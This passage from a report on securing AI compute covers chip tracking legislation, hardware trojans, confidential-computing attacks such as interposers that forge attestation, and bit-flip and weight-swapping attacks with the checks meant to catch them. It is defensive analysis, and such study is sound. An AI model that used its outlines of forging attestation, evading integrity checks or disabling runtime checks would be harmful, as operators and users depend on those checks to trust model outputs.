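where c is about 300,000 kilometres a second and t is the time for the round trip. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the GPU within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A slow reply reveals little, because a congested network could also cause it. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is near an approved site, but cannot find a missing one. It also needs no remote shutdown.

Commentators disagree about whether the bill opens the way to a kill switch. *The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes a clause saying the bill should not be read as requiring mechanisms "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a critic, points out that the bill also orders officials to study further mechanisms, which could include a kill switch. Both can be right, because the bill can order a study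 of kill switches without requiring them. The critic also objects that a compulsory tracking mechanism could introduce new security flaws. That seems right for any mechanism that accepts messages from outside, but not for physical inspections, which add no code to the chip.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, makes a different complaint about the March 2026 version, which calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, so a smuggler might have time to move chips back before an inspector arrived. That version also gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. A June amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would let the department require companies to report chips whose location they could not confirm, including chips with signs of tampering.

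The chip industry's trade group called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. Foster later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could meet them, though never in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. Even if Foster's account is right, Nvidia's ability to add tracking to a chip does not mean it has already done so secretly.

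On 8 December 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes new chip-tracking requirements (Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) confirms that the bill includes the Chip Security Act. Congress had not passed the bill as of 9 December. If it does, the law may require some future GPUs to contain a location mechanism, so finding one would not by itself show that a chip contains a trojan.

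### What would settle an accusation

An earlier dispute shows how long such a claim can remain unresolved without a physical specimen. In October 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese operatives had hidden tiny spy chips on server motherboards made by Supermicro, and that Apple and Amazon were among those affected. All three companies denied it. Bloomberg relied largely on unnamed sources, so outsiders had to weigh anonymous claims against denials from companies with reputations to protect.

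Examining a single board could have done much more to settle the question. Investigators would need to know where the board had been since it left the factory, because anyone who handled it could have added the chip. They could then compare it with the maker's design and with other boards from the same batch. They would also have to show what the extra chip did, for example by recording the data it sent, since an unfamiliar part might be a legitimate substitute. Ideally, a second laboratory would repeat the work on another affected board.

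Clean boards are less conclusive, because if the attackers had altered only the servers going to a few customers, inspectors could examine hundreds of others and find nothing. A trojan inside a GPU would be even harder to find than a chip added to a motherboard, because it would be part of the GPU's own circuitry.

### Comparing chips with their designs

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023) tested a method for finding changes at that scale by comparing four manufactured chips with their design files. The chips came from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre generations, where smaller numbers mean finer circuits. According to Semiconductor Engineering, one team made small changes to the layouts as stand-ins for trojans, and the other had to find every difference between each layout and electron-microscope images of the chip.

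The comparison checks standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each carry out a logical operation. Adding or replacing some of these cells is one way to build a trojan, and the searchers can look for such changes without knowing the trojan's trigger or waiting for it to activate. The stand-ins did not have to work as trojans for the test to be useful, because the method looks for altered cells whatever they do. The comparison might miss a trojan that changed only the wiring between cells, or only the impurities that control how existing transistors conduct.

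The searchers found every change in the three older generations, according to Electronics For You. At 28 nanometres the comparison became difficult, because a speck of dirt could obscure a whole row of cells. Better images might solve this problem. The method produced about 500 false alarms across more than 1.5 million cells, or roughly one per 3,000 cells. A few people could check 500 cells by hand, but a chip with 100 times as many cells would produce 50,000 false alarms at the same rate. The rate might well be higher on a modern GPU, whose circuits are much finer than 28 nanometres.

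Designers might instead try to leave an attacker no room to add anything. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which 23 chip designers in four teams tried to protect 7-nanometre layouts, before manufacture, against three attackers. Even the best-protected layouts still had some weaknesses the attackers could exploit. Finer manufacturing therefore makes trojans harder to see, but attackers can still insert them.

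### Why a GPU buyer cannot repeat the test

A buyer doesn't have the GPU's design files, which are among a chip company's most valuable secrets. The buyer could still photograph two GPUs of the same model and compare the pictures, which might reveal a change to one of them but not a trojan in both.

The layout files would not have settled the H20 dispute either. Puschner and colleagues assumed that the original layout was trustworthy and that the danger came from outsourced manufacturing or transport, whereas the Chinese regulator was worried about something Nvidia itself might have built in. A secret shutdown designed by Nvidia would appear in both the layout and the chip, so comparing the two would not reveal it. An investigator would have to work out what each part of the circuit did, which is a far larger task than spotting differences.

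Imaging also destroys the chip, because the researchers have to strip away layers to photograph the circuits. A buyer can therefore inspect only a sample and hope the rest are the same. If a fraction p of the chips in a large shipment contain a trojan, the chance that a random sample of n misses them all is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose an attacker altered 1% of a shipment of GPUs. A buyer who destroyed 10 of them for inspection would still have about a 90% chance of missing the trojan, even with perfect imaging. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 300 GPUs. At $20,000 each, a recent price for an A100, the chips alone would cost about $6 million. If a foundry had put the trojan in every chip, one perfect inspection would be enough, so sampling is much more useful against a dishonest factory than against someone who intercepts a few deliveries. Because the inspection destroys the chip, buyers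 have to rely on indirect checks such as attestation for the GPUs they use.

### Unlocking a mining card

A hack from November 2026 shows that a chip can contain working parts its buyer isn't supposed to use. Nvidia sold the CMP 170HX for mining cryptocurrency, with 8 gigabytes of usable memory. Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU* reports that an enthusiast unlocked 80 gigabytes and some disabled processing units. The enthusiast used voltage glitching, which briefly disturbs a chip's power supply so that the chip makes a mistake, such as skipping a check. The hack also changed fuses on the card, tiny one-way switches that can record what the factory has enabled.

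The unlocked card resembles an A100, which costs about eight times as much. *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* (Amir, 2026) cautions that only one benchmark supports the claim that the unlocked card is faster than an A100.

None of this involves a trojan. Nvidia had restricted the card to sell it as a cheaper product, and the disabled memory did not harm the owner. An inspector who found unexplained circuitry in a GPU would have to rule out this kind of commercial restriction before suspecting an attack.

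The hack is more worrying for chip tracking, since smugglers have physical access to the chips and plenty of time to work on them. Getting round a memory limit shows that a determined owner may be able to bypass a restriction set at the factory. It does not show that anyone could forge a signed reply to a location check, which would require the secret key or a way to misuse it, but officials would still be unwise to rely on these checks without inspections.

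## Tests of defences: attestation, integrity checks and recomputation

Someone who rents a GPU cannot physically examine its circuits and usually cannot inspect the software on the host computer. Confidential computing is designed to prevent the host's operator from accessing the customer's data. Integrity checks look for changed weights or incorrect arithmetic, and recomputation compares a result with one from another machine.

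### How confidential computing works on a GPU

Nvidia first offered confidential computing on the H100. The GPU has to work with a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the main processor encrypts so that the hypervisor cannot read it. Intel calls its version TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP. Nvidia leaves much of the GPU's part undocumented, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced it together from experiments, patents and driver code:

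1. As the GPU starts, its security processors check Nvidia's signature on each piece of firmware before running it.
2. The driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a secret, then derive separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic.
3. A firewall closes a protected region of GPU memory to the host, along with most of the GPU's control registers. When the researchers read the registers from outside, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values.
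4. The GPU signs an attestation report, using a key derived from a secret that Nvidia fused into the chip at the factory. A program in the virtual machine compares the firmware measurements in the report with Nvidia's approved values.
5. If they match, the user can let work begin. The virtual machine encrypts data and leaves it in a shared staging buffer, and the GPU decrypts it into protected memory. Results return the same way.

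The GPU still computes on unencrypted data. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 also leaves its high-bandwidth memory and the links between GPUs unprotected, while the later B100 encrypts both.

Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypted the contents of its commands to the GPU but not most of the accompanying metadata. A hostile host could change that metadata to reorder, repeat or skip commands. Gu and colleagues could not assess the path that CUDA programs use, because its software is closed-source.

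A valid GPU attestation shows that a genuine GPU started with approved firmware, and the processor's report covers the software in the virtual machine. Neither shows that the software is free of flaws. A vLLM release with a buffer overflow still has the expected measurement, and exploiting the overflow after launch does not change the launch record. The GPU's report does not describe its circuits, so a chip with a hardware trojan could hold a genuine key and pass attestation.

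### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same workloads on B200 GPUs with confidential computing on and off. Turning it on slowed training by 10% to 13%. It slowed language model servers by about 1% to 3% when they were well tuned and by 30% to 40% when they used standard settings.

Most of the slowdown comes from communication. Each command to the GPU takes at least 12 microseconds longer because it travels over an encrypted channel. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, the protection lengthened each step from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds. When the program bundled the commands into one, the step went from 2,500 to 2,589 microseconds. The researchers work for Confidential.ai, a company that presumably benefits from low slowdown figures, but they explain how to reproduce the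 high ones. They measured only speed, not whether the protection holds.

### TEE.fail and its successors

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, disclosed in October 2025, that undermines attestation on current servers. The researchers placed an interposer, a small circuit board, between a server and one of its memory modules to observe the encrypted data passing between them. Intel and AMD use deterministic encryption, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. This let the researchers recognise repeated values and recover a key on which Intel's attestation depends. They could then sign attestation reports for software that had no protection.

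The researchers also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, without breaking into the GPU. A customer would have seen a valid report while the work ran on an unprotected machine. The equipment cost less than $1,000 second-hand. The attacker needed physical access to the server and control of its operating system.

Later work made such attacks cheaper and easier to hide. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an interposer from $159 of parts, excluding labour. An attacker can install it in minutes on a single visit and do the rest in software. The interposer drops chosen writes to memory, and the processor keeps using the old data because the encryption does not show whether data is current. On Intel TDX, the researchers used this to make a virtual machine with a backdoor pass attestation as a trusted one. They also read another virtual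 machine's memory, though The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) points out that they showed this only in TDX's default mode.

Some attacks don't require physical access to the machine. *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious hypervisor can use software alone to read and change the memory of AMD's confidential virtual machines, or to forge their attestation reports. *SKYFALL* describes another software attack on AMD processors, CVE-2026-40671, that leaks data from these virtual machines.

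Attestation can also fail without any forgery. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker can redirect a customer's connection from the verified server to a compromised one. Researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

### Whether physical attacks should count

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that physical attacks of this type remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives this as the reason AMD plans no fix. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the memory encryption hardware has to change, so a software update would not be enough.

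The makers' position is reasonable for a customer in a rented data centre who mainly fears remote intruders or other tenants. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a practitioner whose company uses the technology, describes armed guards and biometric checks at Google's sites, which would make it very hard for a stranger with an interposer to get in.

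But many customers choose confidential computing so that they do not have to trust the provider, whose technicians are already inside the data centre. The exclusion leaves out some of the people these customers most wanted protection from. De Meulemeester and colleagues also list tampering during delivery and access compelled by law enforcement. Confidential computing therefore reduces the number of people a customer has to trust, but the customer still has to trust the provider.

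The customer also needs to know that the machine is in the provider's building. According to the essay, Google's attestation for TDX machines carried no signature to show this, so a report from a machine in someone's basement could look the same as one from Google's building. Chuang and colleagues recommend verifying a machine's location, or accepting only named processors in secure places.

### Why a matching checksum can mislead

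A cryptographic checksum, or hash, is a short value calculated from a file. Changing even one bit of the file almost certainly changes the hash. If a model's publisher signs the hash, users can confirm that they have the weights the publisher released. A signature does not rule out backdoors in those weights, and neither does a safe file format.

Suppose a server loads a model at 9:00 and the hash matches. At 10:00 a Rowhammer attack on a GPU with ECC off flips the top exponent bit of one weight, changing the copy in GPU memory from 0.5 to 32,768. The file on disk still contains 0.5, so repeating the check on the file would not detect the change. The operator would have to hash the copy in GPU memory.

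Warnecke and colleagues built a hardware trojan that swaps weights as they enter the accelerator. A weight stored as 0.5 stays unchanged in memory, so every hash of it matches, but the chip multiplies by a different value. Detecting this requires checking the results of the calculation.

*SilentStriker* (2025), a paper on bit-flip attacks, describes scanning billions of weights for tampering as too resource-intensive to be practical. Whether it is depends on how often the operator scans. Many language models already read all their weights from memory for every step of a reply, so an hourly scan on a large GPU should be practical, though a scan before each reply might not be.

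Even frequent integrity checks can miss bit flips. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) tested checksums on the stored working data that users of an inference server can share. The checksums could miss a flip that happened after the check but before the GPU read the data. vLLM's maintainers declined a proposed patch because they did not consider the attack plausible in current deployments.

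### Checks while the model runs

An operator can check for corrupted weights by running a test input through the model instead of reading the weights themselves. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) does this after the model writes each reply and before the user sees it, using a fixed input and comparing the numbers from the final layer with a saved reference. With a test input of 200 tokens, this caught more than 94% of single-bit flips and nearly all multiple flips, and added about 1% to 7.7% to the running time. By storing a small amount of extra data, *LM-Fix* could also repair damaged weights over 100 times faster than reloading the model.

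The test misses any bit flip that does not change the output for that input. It could catch a trojan that swaps weights on every run, but only if the saved reference came from a clean chip. A trojan that activates only on a trigger would probably stay dormant during the test.

Another method checks a layer's arithmetic by calculating the sum of its outputs in a second way. Suppose a layer multiplies the inputs (1, 2) by a table of weights with rows (3, 4) and (5, 6). The outputs are 1×3 + 2×5 = 13 and 1×4 + 2×6 = 16, which add up to 29. The rows of the table add up to 7 and 11, and 1×7 + 2×11 is also 29. If the chip returned 18 instead of 16, the outputs would add up to 31 and the check would fail. For large tables, the check takes far less work than repeating the multiplication.

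The check has to tolerate small differences because chips round their results. In *Calibrating the Checksum*, Khosla (2026) measured these differences in 20,000 error-free BF16 multiplications and set a limit intended to give one false alarm per million multiplications. The check then caught 304 of 400 flips (76%) in the exponent bits of the output, which is a serious weakness and falls short of the 90% target Khosla had set in advance. It also caught none of 600 flips in the lowest mantissa bits, though those flips matter little.

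Khosla tested only simulated errors, but cites a test on real faulty machines in which a similar check missed the corruption on 14 of the 15.

The check can also pass when a weight is wrong. If the 6 in the example becomes 60 in memory, the outputs add up to 137. Row sums computed from the corrupted weights are 7 and 65, so the expected total, 1×7 + 2×65, is also 137. Saving the row sums when the model loads solves this, because the expected total would still be 29.

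None of these checks helps much if the attacker controls the program that runs them. Someone who has taken over the inference server can switch the checks off, ignore their results or change the model's reply after the checks have run.

### Recomputing the answer elsewhere

A second machine, ideally one that shares no hardware or software with the first, can check a result by repeating the calculation. However, rounding often makes the results differ even when neither machine has been compromised. *LLM-42* (2026) attributes this to batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. Batch size is also the suspected cause of the disputed vLLM bug. *TOPLOC* (2025) adds differences in GPU model, CUDA version and how several GPUs divide the work.

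These differences start small, but a language model generates each token from the ones before it, so one changed token can change the rest of the reply. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites a study of 12 set-ups in which accuracy on a mathematics exam varied by up to 9% and the length of answers by up to 9,000 tokens. Reasoning models diverged on almost every problem within about 100 tokens.

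Special kernels can make results independent of batch size. *DiFR* (2025) notes that a verifier using the same model, software and device can then test whether the results are identical. But the kernels slow matrix multiplication by about 20%, and results still differ between GPU designs.

An operator who checks outputs by recomputing them on a second GPU has to choose between an exact comparison and an independent one. Two identical GPUs running identical software can produce outputs that match to the last bit, but if a foundry put the same trojan in both, their wrong outputs will match too. Two different GPUs are less likely to share a trojan, but the comparison has to allow for rounding differences, and an attacker can hide small changes within that allowance. If both machines run the same release of the inference server, they also share any flaw in it. Recomputation won't reveal a backdoor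 in the weights either, because every machine uses the same weights.

One way to compare different GPUs is to run the first one's reply through the model on the second and compute the probability of each token. A very unlikely token deserves investigation. This takes less time than generating a new reply, because the second GPU can process all the tokens together.

Operators can reduce the extra computation further by checking a random sample of replies. If they recompute 5% of replies, an attacker who alters 60 has about a 95% chance of being caught (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), but one who alters a single important reply has only a 5% chance. Sampling is therefore better at detecting lasting damage, such as a flipped weight, than a targeted change.

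### Proving the answer correct

A cryptographic proof of inference would let a user verify an answer without repeating the calculation or trusting the machine that did it. The provider publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer y, it sends a proof that y = f(x; w), where f is the model's function, x is the user's input and w is the committed weights. If a chip multiplies wrongly or someone changes the answer before it leaves the machine, the provider has no practical way to produce a valid proof for the wrong answer.

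Proof systems usually replace the model's floating-point numbers with whole numbers, which avoids rounding differences but slightly changes the model. The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. In 2024 a system called zkLLM took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights, and a long reply needs many such runs or one large proof covering all its tokens. Newer systems may be faster, but proofs would have to take thousands of times less computation to suit an ordinary chatbot. They make more sense for occasional, valuable decisions.

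Multi-party computation, which splits a calculation so that no single computer sees the data, is also slow. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites a time of about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights. The technique addresses privacy and does not by itself prove that an answer is correct.

A bug in the program that verifies proofs could make every user accept false proofs. A valid proof also doesn't show that the committed weights were good, so a backdoored model would pass verification.

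### The defences against four attacks

The entries in this table are judgements, since nobody has tested all these combinations.

| Attack | Confidential computing | Weight and runtime checks | Recomputation or proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server takeover | Little help if the flaw is inside the protected virtual machine | Weak, because the attacker may control the check | Can reveal altered answers if someone else does the checking, but not stolen data |
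| Bit flips | Little help on an H100; encrypted memory should make flips harder to aim | Good against large changes, if the check covers the copy in GPU memory | Good, if the other machine has intact weights |
| Malicious co-tenant | Good, apart from flaws in the processor's own protection | Can reveal changed weights, but not copied data | Can reveal altered answers, but not copied data |
| Chip trojan | None, because the chip can hold a genuine key | Hashes miss it; arithmetic checks may catch large errors | Recomputation works if the other chip lacks the trojan; a proof works even without another chip of the same kind |
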